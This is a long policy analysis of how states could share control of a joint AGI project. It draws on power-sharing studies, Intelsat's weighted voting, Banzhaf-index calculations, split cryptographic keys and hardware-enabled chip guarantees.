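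They then used a probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to test whether a country's institutions in one year predicted whether it would still be a democracy five years later. The five-year gap reduces the risk of mistaking a desperate reform during a crisis for the crisis's cause. They also accounted for income, growth, population, dependence on fuel exports, ethnic divisions, the age of the democracy, past breakdowns and conditions in neighbouring countries.

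| Type of power-sharing | All democracies | Within ten years of a civil war, moving from a low score to a high one |
|---|---|---|
| Constraining, such as independent courts | A typical increase raised the chance of surviving five years from 95.1% to 97.5% | Chance of survival up 20.9% |
| Inclusive, such as guaranteed seats | No clear effect | Chance of survival up 8.3% |
| Dispersive, such as federalism | No clear effect | Chance of survival down 19.7% |

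Here a typical increase means one standard deviation, and low and high scores are the 10th and 90th percentiles. The rise from 95.1% to 97.5% cuts the risk of breakdown by about half, from 4.9% to 2.5%. Constraining institutions also helped in all ten groups of fragile countries that the study examined separately, including poor, new and ethnically divided democracies. Dispersive institutions did the most damage in countries that had experienced an ethnic war, where the estimated chance of survival was 95.7% with a low score and 61.9% with a high one. One likely reason is that self-rule can give regional leaders the money and armed men to fight the central government.

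The study separately measured how far legislatures restrained the executive, and found no effect on survival. This suggests that adding veto players does not by itself protect a democracy. Constraints helped when they protected individuals, minorities and election losers from whoever was in power.

Guaranteed seats did seem to help against one kind of breakdown. Graham, Miller and Strøm's *Online Appendix for “Safeguarding Democracy”* divides the 37 failures into 21 military coups, eight seizures of power by elected leaders, and eight breakdowns through civil war or violent protest. Inclusive institutions were strongly associated with fewer seizures by elected leaders, perhaps because rivals inside the government could watch one another. This result is the most relevant to an AI oversight body because such a seizure is the failure most like a developer's executive escaping its partners' control,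 but eight cases are too few to rely on heavily.

The appendix also reports that inclusive power-sharing is harmful on its own but more helpful when combined with the other types. A guaranteed seat may be worth more where an independent court can enforce it.

Gates, Graham and colleagues (2016) found in *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace* that only constraining institutions reduced the risk of civil wars starting or recurring. They think inclusive and dispersive arrangements mainly protect leaders, while constraints also protect ordinary people, who then have less reason to join a rebellion. The two studies support each other, but less strongly than independent studies would, because they share several authors and use data from the same research project.

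Countries did not get these institutions at random, and those with independent courts may also have habits of restraint that keep democracy alive. Graham and colleagues tried to allow for this by predicting each country's institutions from influences such as colonial history and an English legal tradition, and got similar results. This method works only if colonial history affects democratic survival solely through these institutions, which is a strong assumption.

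### From countries to AI bodies

The clearest obstacle to applying these results to AI is that they measure success by whether a democracy survives. An AI oversight body could survive for decades while repeatedly approving dangerous training runs, and an arrangement that kept all its members happy might make this more likely.

A state can also leave an AI body and train its own model, whereas communities in a country after a civil war have to keep living together. Election losers can accept defeat because they may win next time, but a country that loses a vote on a decisive training run may not get another chance. An independent court works because officials usually obey it, while an international AI court would depend on national governments to enforce its rulings, including governments that had just lost a case.

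The finding on inclusive power-sharing applies only loosely to the United States and China. Power-sharing helps most where groups have reason to fear each other, which may be true of these two nuclear powers, but the benefit appeared among groups recovering from war inside one country. The case for constraints is somewhat stronger because it depends less on elections or ethnicity. A compulsory independent audit, for example, protects even partners without a veto. The case for constraints is still an argument by analogy, and no AI body has existed long enough to test it.

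### Deadlock, frozen groups and weak accountability

Critics of consociational government say that it makes decisions slow and rigid. Graham and colleagues cite Cyprus in the early 1960s and Lebanon between 1943 and 1975, both of which ended in violence. Delay is a problem for AI too, but how serious it is depends on the decision. A deadlock over starting a run wastes time and money, while one over shutting down escaped agents could do far more harm.

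Critics also argue that guaranteed seats preserve the divisions they were meant to manage. Bosnia reserves its presidency and upper house for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for either, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was discrimination. An AI charter that reserved seats for today's leading developers would similarly shut out a company that reached the frontier later.

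The political scientist Donald Horowitz adds that leaders who share power become vulnerable to hardliners in their own group. The DUP faced this in 2026, when one of its own MPs, Carla Lockhart, complained that blocking O'Neill's engagements while keeping the government going fell "far short" of what most unionists wanted. A government that compromised on a foreign training run could face the same complaint at home.

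Guaranteed seats also weaken accountability, since voters can't easily remove parties that are always in office. In Nigeria, leaders of rival factions used public money to make their deals more attractive. Developers on a shared board might trade approvals instead. One might approve a rival's training run in March in return for approval of its own in April. The vetoes would then seem to be a safeguard, but nobody would use them.

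Defenders of power-sharing, including the political scientists John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary, reply that critics compare it with an alternative that isn't available. Groups that have just fought each other rarely accept being governed by the other side. Of the 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998, all but one produced some form of power-sharing. Graham and colleagues found only two democracies, Lebanon in 1976 and Pakistan in 1999, that broke down soon after a civil war despite above-average inclusion. Northern Ireland's institutions have repeatedly stopped working, but large-scale violence has not returned.

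This reply is persuasive for AI. Neither the United States nor China is likely to join a body that could outvote it on its most important technology, and a slow body that includes both may be more useful than a quick one that includes neither. But the reply justifies only the guarantees that members need to join, not a veto over every inspection or one that a member can use to settle a trade dispute.

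Better design can also reduce the problem of frozen groups. The charter could give a seat to any developer that trains models with more than a stated amount of computing power, and take it away when the developer falls below that amount. Guarantees could expire after five years unless the members renewed them. Veto holders would then have to persuade the other members to keep the veto, whereas in Northern Ireland and Bosnia anyone who wants to remove a veto has to persuade its holders. A great power might refuse to join on those terms, but a company that needs its partners' chips or money would find it harder to refuse.

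## How would states share votes in a joint AGI project?

A company that needs its partners' money can offer them votes in return. Under weighted voting, members have different numbers of votes, usually based on how much they invest or how much they use a service. Several writers have applied this idea to a joint AGI project. Their most concrete plan borrows its rules from Intelsat, a consortium founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites.

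### What Intelsat gave its members

The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite system alone, but it wanted partners for political reasons, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race and hoped that a shared system would win over developing countries. In 1962 it created Comsat to set up the system with other nations. Comsat was a private company, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors.

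The United States negotiated with a small group of allies and kept the UN out because it expected developing countries to insist on one vote per country. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that their technology wasn't good enough and bargained as a bloc instead. Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) records that 15 countries signed the interim agreement in August 1964, and that 11 of the signatures, including those of the United States, Japan and the Vatican, had legal effect.

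Each member had a quota, which set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The first quotas were based on estimates of telephone traffic, including long-distance calls within a country. Counting these calls helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with about 60% of the votes. Members that joined later could together hold at most 17%, which kept the American share above half, according to Forethought's figures.

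The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) required members to aim for unanimity but let them decide ordinary matters by a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could decide those alone. For 14 listed matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and Comsat's pay, the United States needed the agreement of other members holding at least 12.5 votes. It also could not hold a valid meeting unless other members with 8.5 votes attended.

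If the committee had failed to agree for 60 days, the United States needed only 8.5 votes besides its own to pass some urgent decisions. These concerned the satellites for global coverage and related budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so a united Europe could delay such a decision for two months, but the United States could then pass it with the support of those three countries.

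According to Forethought, the members took most decisions unanimously. That may mean the United States compromised to win the extra votes, or that its partners rarely knew enough to object. Comsat managed the design, construction and operation of the satellites, so it had the same information advantage over the committee that a minister has over coalition partners. But members had free access to inventions and technical data, which is more access than most minority partners in an AI company have.

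A member could leave on three months' notice, but it had to pay what it already owed, plus a sum for the future costs of contracts signed before it gave notice. If the two sides couldn't agree on that sum within three months, the committee set it. A member that stayed could refuse to pay for spending above the original $200 million estimate, though its quota would then change.

### How the American share came down

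The allies accepted American dominance partly because the agreement was temporary. The committee had to report on a permanent arrangement by January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference to consider it. Everyone expected Europe's technology to improve, which would give it a stronger position in the next negotiation. The United States accepted a temporary agreement because it cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite.

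The new terms, which took effect in February 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and ended Comsat's role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) also created an assembly in which each state had one vote and decisions on matters of substance needed the support of two thirds of those voting. But the assembly dealt mainly with general policy, and members' shares still determined who sat on the board that ran daily business.

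The old agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it, which favoured the United States during these talks. The parties had aimed to replace it by January 1970, but the United States kept its majority for about three years after that. A firmer deal would have reduced its votes automatically on the target date.

Intelsat succeeded, launching its first satellite in 1965, covering the globe by 1969 and holding a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Its example shows that a dominant country will sometimes accept real limits on its vote. It is weaker evidence that a dominant country would do so for AGI, where the military stakes are higher and an early lead could be permanent.

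### The plan for an "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The paper is presented as work in progress, with the caveat that many of its details are probably wrong, but they still make it possible to work out how much say each partner would have.

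The project would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, but the plan excludes it from the founders so that China is more likely to join later.

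The United States would get 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models on their own, would share 10%. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries would have votes.

The project would hire one or more developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for much larger training runs than they would otherwise attempt. A simple majority of votes would settle most matters. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

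The plain-English draft treaty in the appendix requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions but leaves out the proposal's test of six founders. It also leaves out the split model weights and shared off-switches that the proposal includes to protect against an American takeover. These may be oversights in a short draft, but a small country would need all three provisions in the text it signed.

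The treaty's list of major decisions includes the choice of developer, limits on the values the AI may have, the deployment of a model, the release of its weights, the exclusion of would-be members, enforcement, and amendments to the treaty. Starting a training run isn't on the list, so the United States could approve one with its own 52% of the vote even if every other member objected.

The partners' best chance to influence the run would come earlier, in the vote on the project's responsible scaling policy. The project must follow this policy, which sets the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable, and adopting it takes two thirds of the votes. If the policy required an outside test of the monitoring before any large run, the partners would have a say over the run without voting on it.

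Members would also need permission to train a model of their own with more than 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold for systemic risk in the EU's AI Act. This permission isn't on the list of major decisions either, so the United States could deny it to Japan, for example, without anyone else's support.

The treaty's list of benefits for members includes profits, influence and the right to buy advanced chips, but nothing like Intelsat's promise of technical data. The treaty also has no withdrawal clause. A country that left and trained no large models might still count as in good standing, and so receive some profits and access to models. But the members decide who is in good standing, and a country that loses this status is cut off from all AI-related trade.

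### How much power does a vote give?

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs more than 50 to pass. The first member can pass it with either of the others, but those two cannot pass anything without the first. The member with one vote is therefore as useful an ally as the member with 49.

The Banzhaf index measures this using every combination of members whose yes votes would pass a proposal. A member is decisive in a combination if the proposal would fail without that member's vote. The member's score is the number of times it is decisive, divided by the total for all members. In the example, the first member is decisive three times and the others once each, so their scores are 60%, 20% and 20%.

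Under simple majority in the AGI project, the United States would have 100% of the voting power, because its vote alone would decide every proposal. The partners' 48% would entitle them to profits and to a hearing, but give them no voting power over ordinary business.

For major decisions, the result depends on who buys the 23%. If companies buy all of it, those shares carry no votes, and the United States has 52 of the remaining 77 votes. That is 67.5%, just over two thirds, so the United States meets the voting requirement by itself. The same would be true before any of the 23% is sold, if unsold shares carry no votes.

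The United States would then need only to meet the founder count, by winning over at least five of the other eight founders. There are 93 combinations of five or more, and the United States is decisive in all of them because the others have too few votes to pass anything without it. Each of the other founders is decisive only when exactly four of the remaining seven agree with the United States, which happens in 35 combinations. The total is 93 + (8 × 35), or 373. The United States therefore scores 93/373, about 25%, and each other founder scores 35/373, about 9%.

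The table compares this result with three variations. Where governments buy the 23%, it assumes that they vote as one bloc with the countries that hold the reserved 10%, and that the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally.

| Rule for major decisions | Who buys the 23% | United States | Each other founder | Outside governments as a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of votes and six founders, as in the proposal | Companies | 24.9% | 9.4% | 0% |
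| Two thirds of votes and six founders, as in the proposal | Governments | 19.8% | 7.6% | 19.4% |
| Two thirds of votes only, as in the draft treaty | Companies | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two thirds of votes only, as in the draft treaty | Governments | 49.4% | 0.2% | 49.0% |

Because the founder test is missing, if companies bought the 23%, the United States could act alone to choose the developer, deploy a model, declare a country not in good standing and rewrite the treaty. Even if governments bought the shares, a founder such as the Netherlands would rarely cast the deciding vote.

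The United States could also easily lose its two-thirds share of the votes. If outside governments bought more than one of the 23 percentage points, it would fall below two thirds and need another member's votes. This assumes that the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carries votes, which Forethought does not make clear. If the reserved share carries no votes, the United States has 52 votes out of 67, and governments would have to buy more than 11 points. Allies who wanted to limit American power could pool their money to buy those points before companies did.

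Under the founder test, any four founders can block a major decision. The four chip-supplying countries could do so together, and so could the four smaller members of the Five Eyes. The Five Eyes would need a sixth founder to pass a major decision.

These scores treat every combination of votes as equally likely. In practice, Britain and Australia would often vote with the United States, giving it more influence than its 25% score reflects. The index also counts helping to pass a measure the same as helping to stop one. Under the proposal's rule, the eight smaller founders can stop the United States but can never make it do anything, even if they all agree.

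A partner may also have no seat on the board, because only countries with more than 1% of the investment would get one. If the eight founders divided their 15% according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get far less than 1%. It might then have no representative on the board, even though it would be one of the nine whose agreement matters. Intelsat handled this better by letting members below its 1.5% threshold combine their quotas and share a seat.

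Timing is the larger problem with borrowing from Intelsat. The AGI treaty would also be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI being developed or in 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's partners could wait for a better deal because satellites in 1973 still needed ground stations and customers in other countries. Five years after AGI, the United States might need little from its partners. Those partners would do better to secure their rights at the start, while the project still depends on Dutch chipmaking machines.

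### Buying shares in a company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI, without a new international organisation. People, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in these companies. The country where a company is based would regulate it but promise not to seize it. Bostrom thinks the present system is fairly close to this, since anyone can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta.

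The shares could come in classes with different voting power. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has 10 and a Class C share has 1,000, but all three entitle their holders to part of the profits. Class A might be open to anyone, while the other classes could be limited to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Founders and other key parties might hold Class C.

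A small difference in the number of Class C shares would greatly change how votes are divided. Suppose a company issues a billion Class A shares and 10 million Class C shares. The Class C holders own about 1% of the shares but have about 91% of the votes. A government that bought a fifth of the Class A shares would have less than 2% of the votes. Bostrom stresses that his numbers are only examples and that voting rights should ideally be spread widely, but a company's founders would have strong reason to prefer similar numbers.

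The host government would have the strongest powers. It could forbid the company to deploy a model, or stop it from developing more advanced ones until it met safety standards. If the host were the United States, it could stop the March run by law even if every shareholder wanted to start it. Another government could stop the run only if its shares gave it control of the company.

Bostrom lists six ways for other governments to exert influence. They can vote their shares, regulate sales at home, sue a public benefit corporation that neglects its mission, use diplomacy, and rely on any agreements they have made with the host. As a last resort, they might seize data centres on their own territory. Only the agreements and the seizures go much beyond what a rich country can already do.

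A dissatisfied government could leave by selling its shares, which would be easier than withdrawing from any treaty. But the share price would reflect investors' existing fears, so a government that waited until everyone knew the host was about to break its promises would get little. As a shareholder, it would also learn only what the company told its investors. American law can already restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information in companies important to national security, so Bostrom's plan would work for small countries only if the US government used those powers sparingly.

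### Allies who are consulted but do not vote

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge, considers three ways for the partners to make decisions: consensus, one vote per state, or votes that partly reflect contributions, as at the World Bank. He thinks each would risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects the United States to notify and consult its allies but make the decisions itself.

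This gives a small member less formal power than the Forethought plan does, but the member might well learn more. Belfield argues that a joint project would have to tell its members when a large training run was due, how long it would take, and how much computing power and what data it would use. A member that heard in January about a run planned for March could still object and ask for the risk assessment.

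A US partner's objections would matter only if it could leave the project. The Netherlands and Japan supply equipment for making chips, Britain and Canada have many AI researchers, and Canada and Scandinavia have cheap electricity. Belfield says these countries could threaten to start a project without the United States. He doubts the threat would be fully credible, because Japan and South Korea rely on American protection against China and neither Britain nor France seems likely to replace that protection.

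The partnership would grow in stages, with a decision about the next computing cluster every year or two. At each stage, members could ask for better terms before they paid again. But if the project succeeded, chipmakers might sell their best chips mainly or only to it. A member that left in the first year could return to the ordinary market, but one that left in the sixth might be unable to buy the chips it needed.

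A departing member might still be able to use the project's models, depending on how the project shares them. One of Belfield's two options is to transfer finished models to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, under monitoring to prevent theft and misuse. The other is to give users in those countries access over the internet, and the project could end that access at once.

### Leaving out the superpowers

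*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership without a dominant member. Yoshua Bengio is one of its co-authors, who come from Oxford and many other institutions. Under the proposal, "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research that are too small to compete alone, would build frontier models together so that they don't have to depend on the United States or China.

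The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. Abecassis and colleagues still think the plan is feasible, because members could pool their computers and bet on new methods. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Many of the 87 presumably work in the United States now and might not return.

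Members would regularly share research findings and might all hold licences to the models, so a small member would learn a good deal and could perhaps keep using a model after it left. The blueprint recommends oversight by the member states and considerable freedom for the project's leaders, but it leaves voting shares, vetoes and terms of exit to the founding members.

In a partnership of nine equal members that decided by simple majority, each would score 11% on the Banzhaf index, only slightly more than the 9% of a smaller founder in the Forethought plan. But any five of the nine could order a safety test or postpone the March run, whereas in the Forethought plan even eight could not do so without the United States. Real members would not be equal, and Germany or France would probably ask for more votes than Norway.

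The United States would still have power over the project from outside. According to the blueprint, its computing plans depend in practice on American-designed chips. Washington could block their sale, and no voting rule among the members could prevent that.

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, goes furthest in the other direction. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed it in 2023 as the world's only institution permitted to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on all other such development and share the benefits. The three set aside the question of whether governments would agree. A member of MAGIC could not credibly threaten to start a rival project, because the others would try to stop it. It would therefore depend more on its votes and its right to information than a member of any other scheme described here.

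| | What a small member could learn | What it could block | What it could leave with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | Inventions and technical data | Some major decisions, with enough allies | Technical knowledge, after paying its debts |
| Intelsat for AGI | No stated right to technical information | Major decisions, with three other founders, if the treaty includes the founder test | Some profits and access, if the members consider it in good standing |
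| Bostrom's companies | What shareholders learn | Sales in its own territory | The market price of its shares |
| Belfield's partnership | Probably the timing, size and data of large runs | Nothing by vote | Its own chips, staff and energy; perhaps a licensed model |
| Bridge-power blueprint | Shared research findings | Left to the founders | Perhaps a licence; terms left to the founders |

### Would a joint project be slow, insecure or unfair?

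Even supporters of these plans worry about bureaucracy. Forethought warns that a joint project might fall behind its competitors, or handle AI so incompetently that it lost control of the technology. It proposes letting the United States decide most matters alone and hiring companies for the technical work. That would make the project faster, but mainly by giving up the shared control that was the reason for a joint project. Abecassis and colleagues would rely on independent managers, which brings back the delegation problem.

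Bostrom regards the slowness of treaties as a reason to avoid them. He observes that no international organisation runs a frontier AI project, and that a company can start under existing law and add agreements between governments later. This is a good argument for starting with a company, but a weaker one for leaving the agreements until later, because a company that already has AGI and a supportive host government will have little need to offer foreigners better terms.

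A second worry is that more partners mean more spies. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, had joined the Manhattan Project as a British citizen. Belfield replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence and military technology with its allies. He would keep the computing clusters on American soil and have the American security services protect them. This may satisfy Washington, but the allies would see only what the United States let them see. A small member should therefore ask for its own cleared inspectors in return for accepting such tight security.

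The plans differ on China. Belfield would exclude it because of the risk of espionage, but would show it redacted risk assessments and test results. He also thinks a joint project would frighten China less than a purely American one, since the United States could hardly persuade several allies to join a surprise attack in secret. Forethought would invite China to buy shares as an ordinary member, and Bostrom would let it buy up to perhaps 20% of a company.

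None of this is likely to make China give up its own models. Bostrom concedes this and claims only that a financial stake might make China's efforts less urgent. Forethought's plan needs more, because it relies on a monopoly to give the project time to slow down. If China stayed outside and kept training, the members would feel the same pressure to start in March that rival companies feel now, and they would have to persuade one another before they could respond.

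The last objection is that a few rich countries would decide for everyone. Forethought concedes that its list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to control by one country. Bostrom similarly argues that a project owned by the American government would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere, while anyone with savings could buy shares in the company he proposes. He accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but says they would have even less under the realistic alternatives.

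That defence is fair, but it sets a low standard. Forethought's formula divides half of the reserved 10% equally among countries in good standing and the other half by population. If every country qualified, India, with about 18% of the world's people, would receive roughly 0.9% of the equity. Even if that stake counted as investment, it would be too small for a board seat.

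## Can keys, chips and off-switches enforce a partner's veto?

A member of a joint project can vote against a training run, but the vote can't be enforced if the country that hosts the machines can start the run anyway. Several proposals would build the veto into the machines, so that a run could not start, or a model could not be used, until enough partners had supplied a key. Most of this technology doesn't exist yet, but Britain and the United States tried a simple version on nuclear missiles more than sixty years ago.

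### Two keys for sixty missiles

From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles. The Royal Air Force (RAF) operated them, while American officers kept custody of the warheads. A February 1958 agreement required the two governments to decide jointly on any launch. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead, and the orders to use them came through separate chains of command. Either government could therefore prevent a launch by doing nothing.

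The historians Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, find it "virtually inconceivable" that anyone could have overridden the British veto, because only one American serviceman took part in a launch, at a site full of British crews. They are less sure of the American veto, since British crews could perhaps have armed the missiles alone, although nothing suggests that any crew considered it. In 1960 an equipment fault led to one missile being armed by accident, and engineers then corrected the problem in all of them.

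The need for speed weakened American control further. Under the first plans, the warheads would have stayed in storage, and preparing a missile would have taken at least 24 hours. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so the plan was changed in May 1960 to keep the warheads on the missiles, which cut the time to 15 minutes. The US secretary of state, Christian Herter, was warned that this would leave one of the firing keys as the only real American control, and that Britain could claim just as much control through its own key.

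For a joint decision, the two governments must also be able to reach each other. Sir Kenneth Cross, who commanded Britain's bombers and Thor missiles during the Cuban missile crisis, recalled that neither the Air Ministry nor the American Strategic Air Command answered him, but one of his senior officers remembered continuous contact with both.

The Thor case suggests that a veto is strongest for the party whose own staff run the site. In a joint AI project, that would usually be the developer and its host government. A partner with one key holder in an American data centre would be in the same position as the American officer at an RAF base, and would depend heavily on the quality of the lock. AI also presents two problems that the missiles did not. A training run lasts for months, whereas a launch is a single act, and a trained model can be copied.

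### Six keys out of nine

The Thors needed both keys. With more partners, a project can use threshold approval, in which a decision needs *k* of *n* keys. Any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can then block it, because fewer than *k* keys remain. Under Forethought's proposal, the project would encrypt its model weights and give each of the nine founders a part, and unlocking the weights would take six founders. Any four could keep them locked (9 − 6 + 1).

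Each of the nine founders would hold one of these keys, whereas their votes in the project depend on investment. Unlocking the weights would take six keys, so the United States would need five other founders to unlock them, and six others could do it without the United States. Washington would probably want a rule that made its own key necessary.

Raising *k* makes it harder for a few holders to act alone, but it also means fewer absences are enough to stop everything. The table illustrates this trade-off with invented figures. Each key has a 10% chance of being unavailable when the project needs it, because the holder has lost it or doesn't reply. Separately, each has a 10% chance of being held by someone who would misuse it.

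| Keys needed, out of nine | Holders who can block | Chance that too few keys are available | Chance that misused keys are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | One in a billion | 61% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| 7 | 3 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 9 | 1 | 61% | One in a billion |

Requiring seven keys instead of six makes misuse about 20 times less likely and a lockout about six times more likely. That trade-off may be good for decisions to release a model's weights, where a week's delay does little harm, but it would be bad for orders to shut down escaped agents.

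The table treats the nine keys as independent, but real keys would not be. Allied governments may give way to the same pressure, and if one company made all nine devices, a single flaw could expose them all. The risk of misuse is therefore higher than the table shows.

Permanently losing a key also changes the rule. If the Netherlands lost its key, the threshold would become six of eight, and any three holders could block. After three losses, all six remaining founders would have to agree, and a fourth loss would lock the weights permanently. The charter therefore needs a procedure for replacing keys. That procedure should require the same six approvals, because anyone who could issue new keys alone would effectively control the threshold.

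### How to split a secret

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way of splitting a secret, which can be illustrated on graph paper. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three partners should be able to recover it. A straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and rises by 3 with each step to the right reaches a height of 10 after one step, 13 after two and 16 after three. Each partner gets one of these three points.

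Any two partners can find the secret, 7, by drawing a line through their points and seeing where it meets the axis. A partner with only the first point can draw a line through it to any height on the axis, so the secret could be any number.

Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. A more complicated curve that takes six points to determine gives a six-of-nine rule when nine holders each get one point. Real systems replace ordinary arithmetic with a kind that keeps every possible secret equally likely until the sixth part arrives, so five holders who pool their parts know no more about the secret than a stranger does. Because the model weights are enormous, the founders can encrypt them once and split only the short key that unlocks them.

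Splitting a key protects it only until the holders recombine it. Anyone who sees the complete key then could keep it, so six founders who approve one use of a model might in effect approve every later use. For repeated decisions, it is safer for each founder to keep its own key and sign each decision separately, much as two company officers sign a cheque. Six signatures would permit the March run and nothing else. This works only if the machines will not run without the signatures.

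### Chips that enforce agreed rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that would check everything entering or leaving the chip. The processor could block a large training run that lacked the required signatures, or report how much computing power a run had used without revealing anything else about it. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip. The design would be public so that every government could look for hidden controls.

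The rules would have to change as AI changed. A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), suggests that a small set of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, sign each new version of the rules. All of them would have to sign, so each would have a veto. Smaller states could jointly act as one approver. The drawback is that the rules could only be as strict as the approver most willing to take risks would accept.

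The alternative is to let *k* of *n* votes change the rules, but a major state would want enough votes to block a change by itself. Aarne and Petrie put that number at *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If a change takes six of nine votes, a state with three can't stop the other six from passing it, so it needs four.

Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip would lock if its owner had not installed the next version. This would keep everyone on the current rules, but one approver could halt the whole industry by refusing to sign new ones. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules unchanged, so that those rules would stay in force by default during a dispute.

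If one approver's signature were enough to extend the rules, a government could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If two of three approvers had to sign, any two could threaten to let the rules lapse unless the third made concessions. Aarne and Petrie suggest signing devices that would not sign two conflicting versions, but leave the details to further research. They also consider accepting the full veto, on the grounds that all the main powers should have to consent to AI development that could affect everyone.

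A lapse would do less damage if the chips fell back on a baseline set of rules instead of locking. Small clusters could run anything, and larger ones could still do work the authorities had already approved, such as running a model they had judged safe. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because the approvers could not take it away. A hospital could keep using an approved model to read scans while governments argued, but the March run would have to wait. Approvers might then use their vetoes more readily, because each veto would disrupt less.

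The baseline's permanence is also its main weakness, because nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction. A model that later turned out to be dangerous might stay approved. Aarne and Petrie also expect the baseline to be too difficult for early versions of the technology.

A chip's owner controls which messages reach it, so Petrie and colleagues argue that an off-switch that depends on a stop signal is unreliable. They prefer a licence that expires unless the authorities renew it. If the partners disagree or nobody replies, the licence expires and the run stops.

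Automatic enforcement has a serious drawback. If one power secretly freed its chips from the rules, the other parties' chips would still be bound, and those parties would need the cheat's signature to change the rules. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based only on checking might be more stable between two great powers, since each could respond as soon as it caught the other cheating. But a partner such as Norway could not respond in kind, so a machine that won't start is more useful to it than proof that someone else has broken the rules.

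### What exists and what is only a design

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 such mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ones that would most help an international agreement are the least developed.

| Mechanism | State of development |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres; refusing service to cloud customers | Usable now |
| Checking a chip's location by how long its signals take | Near-term for the software version |
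| Hardware that proves which software a chip is running | On sale for commercial security, but not yet suited to governing large training runs |
| Counting computation on the chip; built-in off-switches; the sealed enclosure with a second processor | Needs research and development |
| Several governments signing before a training run can start | Speculative, with no prototype |

Ansari lists unanswered questions about the joint signatures, including who chooses the signatories and what happens when one doesn't respond. These questions are about the charter, so engineers cannot settle them. A project could agree on the answers before anyone builds a chip.

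Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chips with the new processor built in would replace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. If work started in December 2026, that would happen between 2030 and 2034. Adding devices to existing chips would be quicker but probably less secure.

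Governments and companies are moving faster on tracking. Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to use a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors. The proposed US Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect prohibited users have obtained them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The bill is not yet law, but congressional leaders have cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

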